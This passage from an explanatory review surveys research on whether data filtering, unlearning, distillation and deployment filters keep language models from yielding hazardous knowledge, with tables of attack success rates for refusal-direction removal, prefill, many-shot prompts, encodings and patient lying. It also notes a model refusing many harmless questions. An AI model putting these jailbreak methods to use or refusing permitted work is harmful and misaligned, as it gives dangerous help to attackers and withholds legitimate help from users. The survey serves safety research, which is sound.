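|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answers were scored separately, but when the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The wording of the options may have given away some answers, or the models may have learned some of the facts from documents that the filter missed. Even the unfiltered model had only a little hazardous knowledge, and a larger model would have learned more without filtering.

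### Attacks on missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried two input attacks. One put 16 other questions and their correct answers before the real question, and the other was a version of the GCG search. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, which should disrupt processing in the later layers.

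The filtered models resisted the inputs well, especially when the answers were scored separately. They resisted GCG better than the circuit-broken models on average, but were less resistant to the 16 examples. Overall, the inputs recovered little of the unwanted behaviour from models that had learned little of it in pretraining, as the survival claim predicts.

A third attack changed the models' activations directly. The researchers searched for changes that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to new questions. This worked surprisingly well, even on filtered models, when the answer options were shown, but failed when the answers were scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, an attack can raise a model's score on hazardous questions without recovering any hazardous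 facts, and some of the knowledge "recovered" in other multiple-choice studies may also be test-taking tricks.

### Hidden or gone

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with much less compute, by training a finished model to lose the knowledge. It is hard to tell afterwards whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to access. One check is to train the model further and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

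Retraining quickly undoes most post-training defences. O'Brien and colleagues cite tests from 2024 and 2025, including those by Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues, in which several hundred steps or fewer were enough. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood.

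Retraining on hazardous text is an ambiguous test, though, because the text can teach the model the answers. Retraining on harmless text is less ambiguous. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles had evidently taught the filtered models nothing useful about the hazardous subject, so the circuit-broken model must already have had the knowledge. This fits the stitching study's finding that removing one direction from an unlearned model's activations brought back part of its lost accuracy.

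Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked two defences designed to survive retraining, both applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. TAR rehearses retraining attacks during safety training, and SEAM is designed so that harmful retraining also wrecks the model's general ability. They attacked the models without retraining them, either by editing the refusal direction out of the weights or by supplying a fixed opening for the answer. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

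| Defence | No attack | Fixed opening | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

The last column shows the attacker's best case, since the attacker could try 96 variants of the edit on each request and needed only one to work. A single variant, chosen in advance using other requests, still succeeded 84% of the time against SEAM. The fixed opening did little by comparison, so the table is much stronger evidence that the harmful knowledge was still in the weights than that a simple input could reach it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that such defences suppress failures of refusal without removing the underlying knowledge.

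Filtering offers limited protection too, since the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect it to be harder to find the text to train on. Creating the hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and their accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge to a filtered model, but may need only Wikipedia to attack an unlearned one.

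### When the prompt contains the answer

The prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. A non-expert should be able to answer each question with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This is not restoration in any useful sense, because the input contained the answer, and the first section required an input to bring back something specific without containing it. After filtering, the model could still read what it was given. This ability matters in practice because many assistants can now search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

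Circuit breaking did better on this test. Models trained with it tended to answer incorrectly even when the prompt contained the answer, which is a further sign that the method interferes with how a model handles a topic instead of deleting facts about it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also made the models more resistant to the 16-example attack. But no model withstood being retrained on hazardous text and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

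### Copying only the outputs

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, proposes a way to turn hidden knowledge into missing knowledge. In distillation, a new "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The usual objective is to minimise

E[KL(T(· | x) ‖ S(· | x))]

where T(· | x) is the teacher's probability distribution over next tokens after text x, S(· | x) is the student's, and the average runs over the training texts. In this case the teacher has been through unlearning, and the student starts from fresh weights.

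The teacher's weights do not appear in the formula, so they affect the student only through T. Suppose one teacher never learned a hazardous fact. A second has been through unlearning and holds the fact in its weights, but gives the same outputs as the first on all the training texts. Both would produce the same student, which would have no hidden fact to recover because the first teacher never had it. Retraining the second teacher directly could recover the fact, because its weights still hold it.

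The argument depends on how completely unlearning removes traces of the knowledge from the teacher's outputs. Suppose the original model gave the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 70%. If unlearning brings all four options to exactly 25%, the output no longer shows which one the original model favoured. If the right answer stays at 28%, the student can learn that slight preference, and such traces might add up across thousands of related texts. A teacher that produces the answer only after an unusual prompt is less of a problem, provided the developer keeps such prompts out of the training texts.

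O'Brien and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues reached conclusions similar to their own. They also point out that the students had at most 500 million parameters and were retrained for at most 500 steps, so the method has been tested much less severely than filtering. It also takes more computation than ordinary unlearning, since the developer has to train another network.

### Facts and dispositions

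Filtering training data seems to work much less well on how a model behaves than on what it knows. *Safety Pretraining*, which rewrote harmful web pages as refusals, also trained models on data filtered to remove harmful content. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues did the same, concentrating on toxic text. Both projects then gave their models safety training and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than the unfiltered ones.

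O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts full of examples also worked on them. The result for willingness to help with harm is therefore nearly the opposite of the result for hazardous facts. The same attacks can produce the behaviour in models that saw much less of it in pretraining. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that jailbreaks always restore behaviour learned in pretraining, because the models were small and no filter catches everything.

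Both projects suggested as one explanation that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for dispositions but not for facts. A precise technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them has little to infer it from. But a model that has read about politeness, anger and quarrels knows most of what it needs to write an insult. Deceit is even harder to withhold, because following a detective story already requires a model to track what is true and what a character wants others to believe.

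The distinction between facts and dispositions is still a hypothesis. It was proposed after the results it explains, and the experiments behind it differ in their models, filters and attacks. A direct test would filter a set of facts and a disposition out of the same pretraining data, then attack both in the same model. The distinction is also less clear for skills such as planning, which depend on both specific facts and general ability.

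Adding text to the training data has also had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information instead of only keeping them ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents twice, once with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts during later retraining, but the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about a subject makes a model familiar enough with it to exploit clues in the answers. They had expected better results because Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a model with synthetic documents.

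### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried data removal on a commercial scale. As the news site AsiaOne reported in October 2026, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding data. In Moonshot's tests of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the cyber-related data left in.

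The drop is small compared with what the model gained from its new training. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The unfiltered version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3 and the released version gained 47.7, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

One reason may be that Moonshot did not train the new model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributes the added skill to security material in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and alignment training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.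 Moonshot removed both, so K3.1 Pro had less practice at hacking, but it does not qualify as a model that never learned it.

The other likely reason is that exploiting software is mostly programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find its mistakes and test its own fixes already has most of the skill, and Moonshot deliberately kept those abilities. Moonshot also said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists.

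Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest how much ability was left. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on simulated company networks. Kimi completed the whole attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access, did so in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. None of the networks had active defenders.

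Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Success on those tasks is therefore not evidence either way on whether an input can restore suppressed behaviour. By contrast, Kimi refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct harmful requests until a prefill bypassed its refusals.

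## Why deployed models of 2026 differ in resistance

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model on its own, but a company that sells access to a model can add defences around it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates safeguards in the model, such as filtered training data and refusal training, from safeguards in its deployment, such as monitoring conversations and limiting who can use it. A product can therefore withstand a jailbreak that would work on the model alone.

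### Four products under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2026) compares four leading commercial models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, including role-play, encodings and false claims of authority, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced attacker put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and hacking.

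An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges found that it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. On 600 answers that humans had also labelled, this method wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the counts below are more likely too low than too high.

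| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that the cost for Grok fell to $24 for hacking alone.

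Counts of successful attacks measure resistance more directly than estimated costs do. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok. None of the 1,000 worked on Claude or GPT, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The data therefore support a difference in rates of at least about 20-fold, but the estimated costs differ by a factor of at least 240. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the price of running each model, which is unrelated to its safety.

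A separate test by the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest. But FAR.AI's result for Claude and GPT covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out automated searches that adjust an attack to the target's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Lying patiently to a model may also work. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, then gave information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks.

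FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May shows that a hosted model can be very easy to jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues attacked it through DeepSeek's own service and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, so any filters on the service failed too. One of their jailbreaks had circulated on social media as an attack on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged. DeepSeek can still add defences to its service, but these will not protect copies that people have already downloaded.

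Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers newer models and gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons, and 2.9% and 6.2% on requests about biological weapons. In a contest the same month, people attacked 24 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

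These rates look low partly because they are per attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 51% chance of at least one success at a rate of 1.4%, and a 95% chance at 5.7%. The rates also cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because an attack can work occasionally and still fall far short of the 75% required for a universal jailbreak.

### What a product's score says about its model

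Suppose that under some attack the model complies with a share c of harmful requests, and that the filters stop a share f of the resulting answers. The attacker then gets a harmful answer to a share

c · (1 − f)

of the requests. A model that complies 80% of the time behind filters that stop 95% of its harmful answers gives the attacker 4%. So does a model that complies 10% of the time behind filters that stop 60%. The two products would get the same score, although alignment training has done far more in the second.

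FAR.AI's 75% threshold for counting an attack as universal makes the problem worse. If an attack made the model comply with 90% of requests and the filters stopped a fifth of the answers, the attacker would get answers to 72% of requests, and the attack would not count as universal. A model can therefore comply with most requests under attack and still have no universal jailbreaks recorded.

Successful attacks are more informative than failed ones. When an attack gets a harmful answer out of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model must have complied, whatever filters surround it, and the harmful content must have come from the model, as with a fixed prefill. This supports the claim that the ability to produce such content survives alignment training in these models, though Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate. These results do not measure restoration, because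 the base models are not public.

Timm and colleagues think the strongest products owe their resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced classifiers that screen conversations with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced multilayered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. This explanation is plausible, but Timm and colleagues did not test the products with any layer switched off.

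Grok 4.5 may have safeguards aimed specifically at biological weapons. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks in this area on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A general improvement in alignment should have reduced the number in every area. Either a filter for biology or extra training on biological requests would produce this pattern.

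Limits on access are unlikely to explain FAR.AI's results. OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-5.6 when it came out, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports, but Timm and colleagues had access to all four models and sent them the same attacks.

A product can also change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeatedly giving the same models the same biology questions. Most results stayed flat, but in early November 2026 the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. A looser filter or an unannounced change to the model could explain the jump, and outsiders cannot tell which. The low starting figure also shows that strong safeguards can keep ordinary users from getting answers to harmless questions.

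### Testing the model without its filters

The best test of how much filters contribute to resistance would run the same attacks on the same model with and without them. CL Security Labs reports one such comparison for a model with 405 billion parameters. None of the attacks succeeded on a shared service with the provider's filter, but 26.6% succeeded on a dedicated server without it. One comparison cannot establish how large the gap usually is, but it shows that a filter can be the reason no attacks succeed.

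Published rankings can mix the two kinds of measurement. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their makers' services and open ones locally, without filters. This reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but a closed model's lead over an open one may come from its filters instead of its training.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found signs that models with similarly low attack success rates had different defences. They gave commercial models harmful requests from AdvBench, along with text that seemed to begin a plan for carrying them out. This raised the success rate for Gemini 3 Pro from 1.5% to 75.8%, but the rate stayed low for Grok 4.1 Fast (7.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.5%) and GPT-5.2 (0.2%). Grok's service blocked the requests with error messages from a separate safety mechanism, whereas Claude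 and GPT mostly wrote refusals. The low rate therefore gives some evidence about alignment training in Claude, but very little in Grok. GPT's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's service may have treated the supplied text as an earlier message rather than the start of the answer.

In the main part of the study, Li and colleagues avoided filters by running 32 open models, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on their own computers. They made 4.6 million calls in all. A judge model graded each reply nine times, and the majority grade was used. Two of the three safest models were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. This is some evidence that OpenAI's training produces resistant models even without filters, though GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model. By contrast, supplying the opening of the reply (prefill) raised the attack success rate on Seed-OSS-36B, from the Chinese company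 ByteDance, from 0.6% to 96.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weakness to prefill shows that far larger open models can be just as vulnerable.

### Reasoning before the answer

The three safest models in the study all write out their reasoning before they answer. The mechanisms described earlier suggest why this might help. If alignment training mainly affects the opening of a response, a model that reasons first has another chance to refuse when it begins its answer. Reasoning may also help when a model represents a request as harmful but does not refuse, because the model can state the harm in words that influence the rest of what it writes.

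Ten of the models can either reason before answering or answer immediately, so the two modes can be compared within the same network. The table shows the share of unsafe replies from four of these models on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks.

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning, answer only | With reasoning, thoughts or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
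| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the last column that reasoning often makes models less safe when nobody supplies part of the reply. That column counts a reply as unsafe if the thoughts are harmful, even when the model goes on to refuse. Their judge also sometimes flagged thoughts that only discussed a harmful request. For the answers alone, the average unsafe rate was 10.8% with reasoning and 9.3% without, so reasoning made little difference overall. It made GLM safer and the three Qwen models less safe.

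Reasoning helped more against supplied openings. With the most forceful opening, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe replies to 35.2% of the AdvBench requests when it answered immediately and to none when it reasoned first. But the advantage of reasoning averaged only 5.8 percentage points across all 32 models.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the supplied text opened the reasoning when the model reasoned, but opened the answer when it answered at once. After reasoning, the model still wrote the first words of its final answer, and the benefit is consistent with this giving it another chance to refuse. On SorryBench, nine reasoning models wrote harmful thoughts in 26.0% of cases after the forceful opening, but harmful answers in 16.6%. An attacker who controls the start of the reply can remove this protection by skipping the reasoning, so it matters most in products that don't let users write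 in the model's turn.

Reasoning can also help a model work out a disguised request and then answer it. Base64 encoding raised the jailbreak success rate by a factor of 4.4 on the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which was otherwise one of the safest models. This fits mismatched generalisation. A model can also recognise the harm in a request and still answer it, as OpenAI's o1 models did with past-tense requests.

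Timm and colleagues write that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but reasoning cannot explain the differences on their leaderboard. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning level available. They ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level in the first round, and no attack on either model survived that round.

How a developer uses the reasoning may matter more. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which introduces an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, attributes his new optimism partly to reasoning itself and to monitoring of both the reasoning and the model's internal states. The prefill experiments suggest why monitoring internal states could work, since a probe can detect harm in an answer even when the model fails to refuse. If this monitoring is what protects the strongest products, they use information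 that was already in the model but that alignment training had not reliably connected to refusal.

### Distillation and later training

Developers often teach a smaller model to reason by training it on the reasoning of a stronger one, a form of distillation. DeepSeek did this to several open models with text from its R1 model. Li and colleagues found that the distilled models were generally less safe than the originals. In the worst case, a forceful addition to the end of the user's message worked on 7.9% of AdvBench requests to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct before distillation and 58.6% after.

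Like the loss of refusals after harmless retraining, this is only indirect evidence about inputs. The effect also varied. On SorryBench, the distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave fewer unsafe replies than the original when text was added to the user's message (9.0% compared with 16.1%), but the two were about equally weak against supplied openings.

Later training can also make a model much more resistant. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and a version trained only for reasoning in July. With the forceful opening, the April model gave unsafe replies to 35.0% of SorryBench requests and the July model to 15.2%, although both have the same size and architecture. Across the 32 models, size did not consistently predict safety, and in most families the larger models were easier to attack.

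By contrast, the ordinary version of Mistral's Ministral-3-14B was consistently safer than the version trained for reasoning. Teaching a model to reason therefore does not make it safe unless the developer keeps training it to refuse. Li and colleagues argue that safety should be an explicit goal at every stage of training, but they could not test this directly because the developers had used different data and methods.
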